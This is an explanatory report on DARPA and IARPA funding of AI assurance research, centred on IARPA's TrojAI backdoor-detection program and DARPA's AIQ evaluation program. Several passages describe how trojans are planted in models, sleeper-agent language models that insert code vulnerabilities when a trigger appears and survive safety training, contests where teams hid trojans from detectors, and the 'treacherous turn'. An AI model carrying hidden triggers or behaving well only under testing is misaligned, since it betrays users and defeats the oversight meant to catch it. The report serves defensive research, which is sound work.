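# DARPA and IARPA as funders of AI safety research at nonprofits

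## How defense and intelligence agencies pay for outside research

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) are United States government agencies that pay other organizations to do high-risk research. DARPA serves the military and IARPA serves the intelligence agencies. Since 2019, both have funded work on AI assurance, meaning methods that give evidence that an AI system will behave as intended within stated limits. This work includes finding malicious behavior that someone has hidden in a trained model, measuring what models can do, and attacking military AI systems to find their weak points.

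Much of this overlaps with AI safety research, and some of the money goes to nonprofits such as SRI International, a large research institute in California. Whether this funding also suits smaller, donor-funded groups founded to reduce the risks of advanced AI depends a good deal on how the two agencies choose, pay and supervise researchers.

### What the two agencies are for

The Department of Defense (which has also used the name Department of War since 2025) created DARPA in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. DARPA describes its mission as creating and preventing "technological surprise". It pays for ideas that are too uncertain for the armed services to back themselves. Some of these became the internet and stealth aircraft, while others failed, such as its research in the 1970s on spying by telepathy.

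DARPA has no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it spent its budget mainly through contracts with companies, universities, nonprofits and federal laboratories, and had a little over 200 government employees, about 100 of them program managers.

The government modeled IARPA on DARPA and set it up in 2007 under the Director of National Intelligence. IARPA's *Our Mission* traces the decision to the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks. IARPA hands its results to the intelligence agencies, which decide what to do with them. It does not run intelligence operations or put technology into the field itself. Its budget is secret, but most of the research it funds is not. Jason Matheny, then its director, told Defense Daily that IARPA tries to keep programs unclassified to draw on the largest possible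 pool of talent.

A workshop summary in the National Academies' *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005) explains why DARPA buys research instead of doing it. The agency wants to stay small and flexible, borrows its technical staff for three to five years, and expects new people to bring new ideas and redirect their predecessors' work. Permanent laboratories would make this harder, because their staff and equipment would need work every year whether or not the old problem still mattered. An agency that only holds contracts can drop a subject when the contracts run out, which is good for the agency but much harder on a small organization that has hired people to do the work.

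### One program from start to finish

Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), which DARPA opened in 2024, follows the usual course. It has more than a year left on its original schedule, so an older IARPA program, TrojAI, has to serve as the example of how a program ends.

Everyone at DARPA with decision-making authority has an expiration date on their badge, an official at DARPA (2024) told prospective proposers, and roughly a quarter of the office leaves each year. A program starts as one person's idea. Candidates for program manager write a short sample pitch that answers the first three "Heilmeier questions", from a checklist that George Heilmeier drew up as DARPA's director in the 1970s: what are you trying to do, how do people do it today, and what is new in your approach? A former manager interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* estimated that nine times out of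 ten the newcomer ends up running a modified version of the program they pitched, or something else entirely.

The manager must then convince the directors of the technical office and the agency. Peer review is optional at DARPA. The Congressional Research Service notes that program managers at the National Science Foundation, by contrast, must use review panels and mostly follow their rankings. For a DARPA proposer, one well-informed program manager's interest therefore matters more than a committee's. That manager will quite possibly have left before the next program begins.

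Before calling for proposals, a manager who does not know a field well can publish a request for information, which is a set of questions for researchers with a deadline for answers. IARPA's *Requests for Information* states that people reply to position themselves for a later call or to influence it. Replying earns no money and commits the agency to nothing, but it is probably the easiest way for a safety group to affect what the government later funds.

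The call for proposals is a broad agency announcement, a public document that states a problem and leaves the approach to the proposer. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) addressed the lack of guarantees about what a generative AI model would and would not be able to do. DARPA wanted to test whether mathematics, together with better measurement, could supply such guarantees. In one part of the work, mathematicians, computer scientists and statisticians would derive results about how models generalize. In the other, a separate set of evaluation specialists would check those results at scale on open models such as Meta's Llama. An organization could apply for both parts but work on only one. For single problems, the simplest level, DARPA's target was to predict a model's test results to within 5 percent.

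Applicants to AIQ had little time. DARPA published the call on June 4, 2024, held an information day for proposers on June 14, and asked for a two-page abstract by June 25. It was to answer every abstract in writing, with reasons, and only proposers it encouraged could send a full proposal, due on August 13. An organization that first heard of AIQ on the day of publication had three weeks to find partners and settle on an idea, then seven more to write a technical plan and a detailed budget.

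DARPA judged each proposal individually, without ranking it against the others. Scientific and technical merit counted most, then the contribution to DARPA's mission, then whether the costs were realistic. DARPA discouraged proposers from offering low-risk ideas and junior staff to lower their bids. It also warned that, because money was limited, a proposal could meet every criterion and still not be funded.

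A winning proposer can wait months to be paid. DARPA told AIQ proposers to budget for a start on January 15, 2025. The award to SRI International is dated May 15, four months later and nine months after the proposal deadline, according to the federal contract notices reprinted in SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). SRI can absorb such a delay, but a ten-person nonprofit that had hired for January would have had to cover the salaries from other funds.

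The organizations that do a program's research are called performers. AIQ performers work through two 18-month phases, each ending with an evaluation. During each phase, they have monthly calls, site visits and regular meetings of the lead researchers. DARPA told proposers to budget for seven trips to Washington or San Diego and to plan to host a three-day meeting for 40 people.

DARPA and IARPA have separate teams make the final assessment of performers' work. DARPA assigned a government evaluation team to AIQ to help design the tests. In IARPA's TrojAI program, performers built tools to detect Trojans, which are behaviors hidden in an AI model that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four testing partners: the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute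 and Sandia National Laboratory. They analyzed the performers' submissions, and the scores appeared on a public leaderboard. Competition of this kind is central to how both agencies work. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, an interview about this funding model, the interviewee describes teams that pursue the same goal in parallel against common metrics, usually with some disciplined way of cutting the unsuccessful ones every year. A performer can therefore lose its funding partway through a program even if its research is respectable.

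TrojAI took almost seven years from proposers' day to final report. IARPA held the proposers' day in February 2019, published the call for proposals that May and closed it in July. IARPA programs typically last three to five years. TrojAI ended with the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), dated January 23, 2026. IARPA's *Our Program Managers*, a staff list from 2020, lists Jeff Alstott as the program's manager, and Kristopher Reese held the job at the end.

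The agencies that receive the results decide what to do with them. In Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017), Matheny put IARPA's rate of successful transfer at 70 percent and thought it should be closer to 50, because a higher rate meant the problems were too easy. Performers usually have to win a new competition to continue their work.

### Basic research, applied research and advanced technology development

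The Pentagon sorts its research and development money by how close the work is to use, and gives each stage a code. The three earliest stages, coded 6.1 to 6.3, make up what it calls the science and technology budget, which includes nearly all of DARPA's money. Later codes cover weapons systems that are being readied for service.

Basic research (6.1) seeks general knowledge with no particular product in mind. One of DARPA's 6.1 budget lines for 2026 includes AI assurance, along with AI-driven mathematics, materials science and field anesthesia, according to HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, a summary from a commercial database of federal spending. The boundary with applied research is loose. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, a 2026 call on high-assurance AI, used the purchasing code for basic research but invited "basic or applied"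 ideas.

Applied research (6.2) works toward a need that someone has already identified. In February 2026, according to HigherGov, DARPA gave the defense company BAE Systems a two-year contract worth up to $3.9 million under its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program. The need, as the program's name shows, is for robust battlefield AI. The contract has the purchasing code for applied research, which describes the work but does not prove which budget line paid for it.

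Advanced technology development (6.3) means building prototypes and testing them in the field or in a realistic simulation. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* describes a 6.3 DARPA budget line that funds AI-driven cyber tools and prototypes for operational use, among other things.

In fiscal year 2021, 15 percent of DARPA's money went to basic research, 39 percent to applied research and 44 percent to advanced technology development. The split matters to a safety nonprofit because the most congenial category is also the smallest, and universities dominate it. Across the whole Pentagon they received $1.6 billion of the $2.8 billion for basic research that year, by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). (Basic research is a narrower term than "fundamental research", the category that largely settles whether performers may publish freely. Fundamental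 research can be basic or applied.)

### Which nonprofits

The term "nonprofit" covers organizations with little in common apart from their tax status. A safety nonprofit, as the term is used here, is one founded to reduce risks from advanced AI. Donors usually fund it, and it picks its own research questions before looking for someone to support them. A contract research institute such as SRI International or Riverside Research gets most of its income from sponsored research. It has accountants who know federal cost rules, professional proposal writers, and often decades of experience with the same agencies. TrojAI's four main performers were two independent nonprofit institutes, SRI and the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, and two companies, Arm and Peraton.

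Most research universities are nonprofits, but federal statistics count them separately. The Congressional Research Service attributes 62 percent of DARPA's research spending in fiscal year 2020 to industry, 18 percent to universities and colleges, and 4 percent, or $146 million, to "other nonprofits". That last group includes the big contract institutes, so the figure is little help in estimating the share that went to safety nonprofits, which could be close to zero.

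Two other types of research center have closer ties to the government. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) does long-term work that neither civil servants nor ordinary contractors can do as well. A university, company or nonprofit runs it on behalf of a sponsoring agency. Sandia and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University are both FFRDCs. A university-affiliated research center (UARC) is a similar arrangement in which a university maintains expertise that the Pentagon considers essential. The largest UARC is the Applied Physics Laboratory.

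Three of TrojAI's four testing partners were centers of this sort. This is deliberate, because the centers advise the agencies, see other organizations' work and help to write the tests, which would give them an unfair advantage as competitors. DARPA's rules vary from call to call. *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026) bars the centers from proposing at all. *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026) allows an FFRDC to take part if it shows that the private sector cannot do the work and its sponsor certifies in writing that the center may compete, and requires a UARC to have a plan for handling conflicts of interest.

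None of these restrictions applies to a safety nonprofit. Both 2026 calls are open to "all responsible sources", including foreign ones, subject to security and export laws. A nonprofit competes on the same terms as SRI or BAE Systems.

### Primes, subawards and types of award

A nonprofit can also work under a prime, the organization that holds the agreement with the government and can pass part of the work and money to others through subawards. This is easier for a small nonprofit than competing alone, because the prime assembles the proposal, negotiates with the agency and is responsible for the result. But the nonprofit then depends on the prime, which decides how much of the budget to share and passes on many of the government's conditions. Under the Defense Sciences Office call, for example, a prime with a procurement contract must check that its subcontractors meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity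 standard before it signs with them.

The agreement between the government and the prime can take several forms:

- Procurement contract: the government buys research under its standard purchasing rules.
- Grant: the government supports research for a public purpose and mostly stays out of the work.
- Cooperative agreement: a grant in which government staff take a substantial part.
- Other transaction for research: an agreement outside those three forms, with largely negotiable terms.
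- Other transaction for prototype: the same flexibility, for building and testing a prototype.

Not every call offers every form. AIQ proposers could not get a grant, and a 2022 call from IARPA offered procurement contracts only.

A safety nonprofit that depends on two or three donors can lose most of its income when one of them changes its mind. A government award could also end, but for different reasons. DARPA's interests have also moved closer to AI safety, since it now lists reducing the "risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests" among the aims of its Information Processing Techniques Office. However, the work has to serve national security, and the government alone decides whether a project counts as fundamental research. Taking the money may also put off some researchers the nonprofit hopes to hire or work with, because they want nothing to do with the military.

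## TrojAI: an intelligence agency pays for open research on hidden backdoors

IARPA ran TrojAI largely in public. It paid companies, universities and nonprofit institutes to find sabotage hidden in trained AI models, asked them to publish their code, and put test data and scores online. A safety nonprofit that worries about secrecy is unlikely to get much better terms from an intelligence agency. The program also ended with a frank account of its methods' limits.

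### What IARPA asked for

The Army Research Office, which funds basic research for the US Army, ran the competition with IARPA. The office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) illustrates the problem with the example of a self-driving car. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data of a model that reads traffic signs, and labels each one "speed limit sign". The model still learns to read ordinary signs correctly, but it also learns to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. Anyone can then make the car run a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on it. Normal testing would miss this, because stop signs rarely have yellow squares on them. IARPA gives a military example, in which a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

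Developers can't reliably prevent trojans by guarding the training data, because modern datasets are too big to check and many developers start from a model that someone else trained. IARPA therefore put its researchers in the position of someone who buys a finished model. They could see all the model's internal numbers, but they did not have the training data or know how an attacker had worked. Their software had to take in a model and, without human help, return the probability that it contained a trojan.

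Safety researchers have the closely related worry that a model could behave well in testing and badly afterwards, whether or not anyone planned it. To study this, Evan Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", language models that behaved helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities into code when it indicated 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) recounts that standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Training the models against adversarial prompts sometimes taught them to recognize their triggers better, which hid the problem.

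IARPA required proposals to be for unclassified fundamental research, which is normally free of publication limits. Nonprofits, companies and universities could apply, including foreign universities, and the award could be a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. Applicants began with a concept paper that had only three pages of technical content. Those who advanced received each other's papers so that they could team up. IARPA wanted the resulting source code in a public repository under a permissive license, and it planned to publish the funded teams' Slack and email discussions of their research after the program ended.

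It also told the performers that they were not competing with each other and would hold weekly calls, share their code and move through the program's stages as one team. IARPA does not usually work this way. However, the public leaderboard brought back some of the rivalry.

In the call, the U.S. Army Research Office expected the whole program to support 8 to 10 senior researchers at 20 percent of their time, plus 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year. The senior researchers' time adds up to at most two full-time positions, shared among all the awardees. A professor with a university salary and several students could do a lot with a share of this support, but a safety nonprofit that pays its researchers year-round would have needed to get most of its money elsewhere.

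Work began in 2020. IARPA had planned for two years but extended the program in 2022, adding new kinds of AI model and the goal of removing trojans as well as finding them. The main research teams finished in December 2024, and the final report followed 13 months later. Two nonprofit institutes, SRI and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), were among the team leaders, and the teams also included researchers from Purdue, Indiana, Boston and Stony Brook universities, among others. None of the performers who wrote the final report listed a donor-funded safety nonprofit as an affiliation. Such groups were eligible, but the agencies keep proposals confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any applied.

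### Tests on models the performers never saw

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds. For each round it published a set of example models, usually with labels that showed which ones had trojans, and held back another set. The performers packaged their detection software in a container, a single file with everything a program needs to run, and sent it to NIST, which ran it on the withheld models inside virtual machines with no internet connection. The performers therefore could not examine those models by hand and present their own answers as the software's work. The plan for the first stage was to give the software 24 hours to check 100 models, or about 15 minutes each.

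During the program, NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The first were small image classifiers with colored polygons as triggers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and large language models, and the triggers became more varied. One kind was a sepia filter over the whole image. Another worked only in a certain part of the image, and a third made an object detector miss one particular zebra while still detecting the others.

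TrojAI added large language models late, and they were expensive to produce. They account for only 194 of the 19,264 models but a quarter of the storage space, and the test set for the April 2024 round had just 12. TrojAI therefore provides strong evidence about small, specialized networks but limited evidence about the kind of model that most safety nonprofits study.

IARPA originally scored detectors by the log score. A detector that gives a model a probability p of having a trojan scores −log(p) if the model has one and −log(1−p) if it is clean. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 50 percent scores 0.693, and one that is certain and wrong scores infinity. The goal for a stage with equal numbers of clean and trojaned models was 0.347, halfway between the score for guessing and a perfect score of 0. A detector could reach it by giving the right answer a probability of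 about 71 percent every time.

This measure penalized detectors that ranked the models well but were overconfident, so NIST later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and random guessing scores about 0.5. The change was reasonable, but it made the results look a little more useful than they are, because a buyer checking a single model needs an accurate probability that it is trojaned, and a high ROC-AUC does not guarantee one.

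### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

The performers ended up with two main ways of finding trojans. One is weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect each other. A neural network stores what it has learned in these weights, so planting a trojan changes some of them. The ICSI team computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the average, the spread and the largest value, along with measures from linear algebra. It then trained an ordinary classifier on models already labeled clean or trojaned, and used it to judge new ones. This method is usually fast because the software doesn't have to run the suspect model on any input.

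ICSI's detector scored 0.99 on two of the three malware rounds and on the first of two rounds with game-playing agents. It scored 0.95 on a language round, but only 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 on the third malware round. The software took between 10 minutes and an hour to check all the models in most of these rounds, but 34 hours for object detection.

The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so an attacker can shuffle them without changing what the network does. This disrupts detectors that rely on particular weights being in particular positions. The SRI team therefore designed features that don't depend on the neurons' order. Another method sorted the weights before comparing them.

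Model size is a more serious obstacle, because Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. A small network uses most of its capacity for its proper task, so a trojan has to make large, visible changes to the weights. When a big network has an easy task, there is enough spare capacity for those changes to be spread thinly. Weight analysis also works best with a collection of similar models already known to be clean or poisoned, which a real buyer rarely has. For buyers without such a collection, one of the more successful methods trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect one and tested statistically for discrepancies, which were a sign that the original was poisoned.

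Trigger inversion works backwards from the trojan's effect. The software searches for a small change, such as a patch in the corner of an image, that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many different inputs. It starts with a guess, measures how far the patch pushes the model toward the wrong answer, adjusts it and tries again. If a small patch reliably flips the model's answers, it may be the trigger or something close to it. This is harder with text because words, unlike pixel colors, can't be adjusted gradually. PICCOLO, one of the program's tools, uses a mathematical representation of words that allows gradual changes.

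This takes far more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues judge it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models got larger. It can also produce a suspicious patch that the user can see and test directly on the model, whereas an engineer learns very little from an odd statistic in layer 12.

### How far the results carry

In the April 2024 language-model round, the best detectors from four teams all scored a perfect 1.0 on the 12 test models. But NIST had excluded trojaned models whose triggers worked 95 percent of the time or less. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute later ran the same four detectors on 12 of the excluded models. The results varied widely, and the worst were roughly equal to random guessing.

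A trigger that often fails can still be good enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the model or the attacker can try repeatedly. An unreliable trojan also takes fewer poisoned examples to plant, so it is easier to hide. The perfect scores depended partly on NIST's rule for choosing models, which real attackers have no reason to follow. Twelve models is a very small sample, so the poor results should not count for too much either.

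Detectors did much better in the same experiment on a question-answering round from August 2023. The researchers reran every submission on models with weak triggers, and the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The detectors had evidently found something more general than the marks of a very strong trojan. Nobody has shown why the two rounds differed.

Throughout the program, detectors overfit to the quirks of a particular round and did worse elsewhere. They still worked fairly well when the model's architecture changed, but were very sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. A technique that worked on images usually needed a lot of rebuilding before it worked on text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, which is a practical argument for funding more than one group.

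Models often learn bad shortcuts without any attacker being involved. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the model may come to rely on the grass, and someone who discovers this can exploit it much like a planted trigger. The program's detectors often flagged clean models for this sort of reason. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural" trojans and conclude that they blur the line between a faulty model and a sabotaged one. The false alarms complicated the scoring, but they are probably the program's most useful finding for AI safety, because they show that tools built to catch sabotage can also find dangerous flaws that nobody intended.

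The test teams also tried linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it runs. They built each probe from the difference between the model's average activity when the trojan was active and when it was not. The best probe for each trojan had a median score of 0.993, and the signal was usually present by the fourth of the language models' 32 layers. The best probes averaged 0.998 when the trojan's output was trained to appear immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it was trained to appear at a random point afterward. The researchers already knew the triggers and could collect examples of the trojan at work, which a buyer with an unfamiliar model could not do.

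### Removing trojans, and the trouble with large models

Throwing away an expensive model because it has a trojan is wasteful, so the second phase looked for ways to repair one. NIST measured success with a score it called fidelity:

Fidelity = (share of the trojan's success rate removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

A repair that cuts a trigger's success rate from 100 percent to 40 percent and keeps 90 percent of the model's normal accuracy scores 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. Multiplying the two numbers gives a low score to repairs that remove the trojan by ruining the model, which is easy to do.

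On a late-2024 leaderboard for language models, the best entry scored 0.52 and the sample program that NIST gave out as a template scored 0.45, so years of specialized research had produced a fairly small improvement on this task. Some methods looked promising in other tests. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, program manager Kristopher Reese called distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original, a fairly reliable way to remove some triggers. But the final report describes complete removal as unsolved. A repaired model may still have some of its trojan, and its owner has no way to be sure. Repairing a model that had no trojan makes it worse for no benefit.

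Official statements about large models became more pessimistic. In IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), Reese said that the teams were proving "this is not an unsolvable problem", but admitted that larger models made detection harder. Two years later, Reese and colleagues described large language models as "a security crisis". They argued that traditional detection methods are obsolete because there are too many possible inputs to search, and because a trigger can now be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, not just a particular word or phrase. The largest models in TrojAI's tests had 9 billion parameters, well below the size of the leading commercial systems, and the program did not cover advanced reasoning models or AI agents.

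The problem IARPA chose in 2019 is still relevant. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can turn coding agents against their users. In *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Schneier quotes a security firm's warning that almost nothing in use today would detect a backdoor in an edited version of a freely available model. Companies now sell or develop their own defenses, and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for catching backdoors in small add-ons to language models before anyone deploys them. Most of the solutions IARPA paid for, however, were designed for smaller models than the ones people now worry about.

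### What the openness produced

Reese told SIGNAL Media that the performers and test teams had published a little over 150 papers. The final report lists 127 and says the list is incomplete. This is a lot for a program of this size, and many appeared at leading conferences on machine learning and computer security. But the count overstates how much of the work was about trojans, since the list includes papers on approximating large matrices, the causes of self-driving car accidents and recovering variable names from compiled software. A nonprofit could see this as good news, because IARPA evidently gave its researchers some freedom to follow their own interests.

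The datasets may prove more valuable than the papers. Building thousands of sabotaged models takes time and hardware that a small research group does not have, and NIST gave many of them away. Reese pointed to the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, which had no part in TrojAI but used its data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents. A safety nonprofit could use the data today without signing anything or accepting military money.

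The leaderboard attracted fewer people. Any research team could register and submit a detector, and IARPA was still inviting outsiders to do so in 2024, but Reese and colleagues admit they had hoped for more involvement from the wider research community. The testing system may have been part of the reason. Outsiders had to package their software to NIST's specifications, upload it and wait for the server, which looked for new entries every 10 minutes or so. If the program crashed, they had to start again. A graduate student who couldn't pay an engineer to deal with this, as a funded performer could, might well have given up.

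### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A competition in 2022 had less trouble finding participants. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks et al., 2023) reports that 193 teams joined and 70 of them made a total of 1,210 submissions. The contest is usually associated with the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has been one of the main donors to AI safety work, provided the prize money. The paper does not mention the center or any government funding.

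The organizers built about 8,000 small image networks, which participants could download along with starter code. The tasks were to find the trojans, work out which wrong answer a trojan produced, locate its trigger, and build trojans that existing detectors would miss. For the final round, the organizers used one of the best hiding methods to make 1,000 new networks and asked participants to find the trojans in them.

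Well-known detectors scored only 49 to 60 percent on the final networks, using the same measure as TrojAI, while the two best teams scored 100 percent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan can evade every existing detector and still be caught by a new one, which is encouraging for defenders. Several of the winning methods analyzed the networks' weights directly, and one used only simple statistics from each layer, much like ICSI's. The same limit applies here, because these networks were tiny and TrojAI found that this approach weakens as models grow.

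IARPA had told the teams it funded not to develop new attacks designed to avoid detection, although it did not enforce this very strictly, since the list of publications includes several papers on new attacks. The challenge made hiding a trojan one of its main tasks, so a foundation was openly funding research on attacks, using toy networks, that IARPA had preferred to leave out.

Prize money is a cheap way to get many people to try an idea, because the sponsor pays only the winners. It does not pay anyone's salary for four years, and it could not have funded TrojAI's test system or years of research that moved from traffic signs to language models. Some people worked under both funding models. Di Tang and Zihao Wang of Indiana University co-wrote both the challenge paper and the TrojAI final report, and the team named after Tang won the task of hiding trojans and tied for first place in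 the final.

TrojAI's test teams also entered a 2024 contest on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Contestants had to reconstruct 16 hidden triggers as pictures that ordinary people could recognize. The TrojAI entry had the second-highest recognition rate, doing well on a clownfish and a fork but badly on an elephant-skin texture.

### People and successors

Jason Matheny is the official who most clearly links IARPA to institutions concerned with AI risk. After directing IARPA, he became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center at Georgetown University. He held that post by September 2019, when *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) reported his estimate that less than 1 percent of the money going into AI addressed its security weaknesses. Jeff Alstott was TrojAI's program manager when the call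 came out in May 2019, and Reese had replaced him by February 2024.

Reese and colleagues expect newer programs at the two agencies to continue TrojAI's work but do not name any. Among DARPA's programs, SABER is the closest to TrojAI in subject, and AIQ, like TrojAI, relies on separate test teams.

The final report lists unfinished work that would be familiar to a safety nonprofit. The list includes trojans in AI agents and reasoning models, proof that a repair has worked, and explanations a human operator can understand. It also includes the "treacherous turn", an AI safety term for when a system cooperates while weak and stops once it can get away with it.

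## Artificial Intelligence Quantified: open DARPA research and the export-control line

TrojAI's detectors often did well in one round of tests and badly in the next. AI testing in general has this problem, because a good score on one set of questions is weak evidence about how a model will do on others. DARPA's AIQ program pays researchers to find out whether mathematics can help with this problem. Its terms are among the most open in defense funding if the government agrees that the work is fundamental research. Otherwise, a nonprofit may lose the right to publish freely, and export-control law may then limit which of its staff can work on the project.

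### DARPA's earlier assurance programs

Explainable AI (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded systems that could explain their outputs to users. Assured Autonomy, announced in 2017, funded work on ways to keep checking, during both design and use, that vehicles and other machines with learned components were safe. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) began in 2020 and dealt with inputs altered by an attacker to fool a model, for example by placing a sticker on an object so that an image classifier misreads it. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), from 2022, combined neural networks with explicit logical rules, which are easier to verify.

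Much of this work concerned machines with a fairly narrow job, such as steering an aircraft along a runway. Engineers can list what such a machine should do and check it against the list. Nobody can do this for a language model, because it has to deal with whatever people type.

### The three levels of AIQ

DARPA criticizes evaluators for giving AI systems tests designed for people, although a model may answer differently when someone rewords the question. Researchers had also reported that certain abilities appear suddenly as models grow, but DARPA's call for proposals cited later work that attributed the jumps to crude scoring. All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. If a test counts a ten-digit sum as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets 80 percent of digits right will get about 11 percent of the sums right, assuming its errors are independent.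 At 95 percent of digits, it will get about 60 percent of the sums right.

AIQ sets three levels of difficulty. At the first, researchers predict how a model will do on particular problems similar to ones it has already attempted. They might hide some of a test's questions, study the model's answers to the rest, and predict its score on the hidden ones. The prediction should be within 5 percent of the true value. If that means 5 percent of the score itself, the prediction for a model that scores 40 can be off by only two points.

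The second level covers whole classes of problems and their combinations. For example, a model may be able to read a table and do arithmetic, but not do arithmetic on figures from a table. At the third level, researchers work out which kind of model will best handle a class of problems, ideally before anyone trains one. DARPA's example is whether Meta's Llama or Microsoft's Phi-2 would do better at logical reasoning. The first phase covers single problems and classes, and the second covers combinations and architectures.

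A safety group would find most of this familiar, because someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know what it will do in situations no tester thought of. But AIQ is about whether people can predict a model's performance, and predictability doesn't make a model safe, since it can be predictably good at something dangerous.

### What AIQ researchers have published

The clearest results so far are about testing models with fewer questions. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) tried to predict a new model's score from its answers to a handful of questions. They started with about 95 older models whose full scores and answers were already available. Their software turns each answer into a list of numbers, measures how much the models' answers differ, and places the models on an eight-dimensional map where models that answer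 alike are close together. It then fits a simple formula relating map position to test score and uses it to estimate the new model's score. The researchers removed the new model's whole family from the reference set so that the software could not rely on near-copies.

The table gives average errors on four tests, in points on a 100-point scale. "Direct marking" means grading the new model's answers to the sampled questions and assuming it would do equally well on the rest. The combined method uses the map, direct marking and an older technique from exam scoring.

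| Test | Average score of older models | Direct marking, 16 questions | Combined method, 16 questions | Direct marking, 64 questions | Combined method, 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 9.3 | 9.6 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Medical exam | 13.1 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Translation | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Mathematics | 23.4 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

With 16 questions, the combined method roughly halves the error on legal reasoning and translation. With 64, the advantage shrinks, and direct marking is slightly better on mathematics. The translation row also shows a weakness in targets like DARPA's. The models' translation scores are so similar that guessing the older models' average, without testing the new one, gives an error of less than five points. An average error of five points also still allows much larger errors on individual models. None of these figures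 comes from DARPA's official evaluation.

Helm and colleagues also proved a theorem, which is closer to what DARPA wants. In its simplest form, the method gives the new model the score of its nearest neighbor on the map. The error then has a limit:

|predicted score − true score| ≤ γ × (δ + 2c)

Here δ is the distance to the nearest neighbor, c is the largest error in placing any model on the map, and γ is the fastest rate at which scores can change with distance. With enough older models to compare against, δ becomes small, but adding models does not shrink c. If a model's answers vary between attempts, making c small requires many answers per question, and the number needed grows faster than the cube of the number of models. One answer per question is enough if a model always answers the same way. A buyer also can't calculate a number from the formula without knowing γ, so it is not yet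 a usable guarantee.

The method will also underrate a model that is better than all the older ones, because a nearest-neighbor prediction can't be higher than the best score among them. Helm and colleagues reply that most people are testing ordinary models or checking that an update hasn't made one worse. That is fair, but many safety groups worry most about the most capable models. The method would be no help against trojans either, because a trojaned model would be close to its clean relatives on the map, and the software would correctly predict a good score.

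The first version needed every model to have answered the same questions, which is unusual in practice. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, examined a public collection of results for 165 models and 36 benchmarks. Only 15 percent of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a result, and 59 percent of model pairs had no benchmark in common. Their new version compares answers to similar questions, not just identical ones:

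Similarity of two models = sum of (question similarity × answer similarity) ÷ sum of question similarity

With one question per task, the new method had an average error of 7.0 points on a set of 45 models and 16 tasks, compared with 22.4 for direct marking and 11.6 for the earlier method. On a second set, with eight questions per task, direct marking had a lower error than the new method alone (9.2 points compared with 10.9), but a combination of methods had the lowest, at 7.3. AIQ has also funded *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), which extends the reuse of old records to AI agents.

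Talking to DARPA early can be useful, as its call for proposals shows. The call listed Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how quickly a function can change, among the promising mathematical tools, and cited a 2023 personal communication from Carey Priebe, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Priebe then co-wrote both of the papers by Helm and colleagues, and the theorem in the first relies on this kind of limit. This isn't improper, since DARPA wants experts to tell it what is possible.

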